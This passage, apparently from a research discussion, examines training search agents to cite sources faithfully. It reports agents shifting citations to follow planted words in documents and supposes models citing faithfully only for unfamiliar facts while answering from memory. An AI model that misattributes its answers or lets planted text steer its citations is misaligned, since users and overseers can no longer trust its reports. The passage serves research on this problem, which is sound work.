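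Rewarding right answers is not enough. The search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested had been trained this way and still moved their citations to follow planted words. Documents with invented facts would be better training material, because the model could get the answer only by reading them. The model might still learn to cite faithfully only for unfamiliar facts, and keep answering from memory when a document contains something it already knows.
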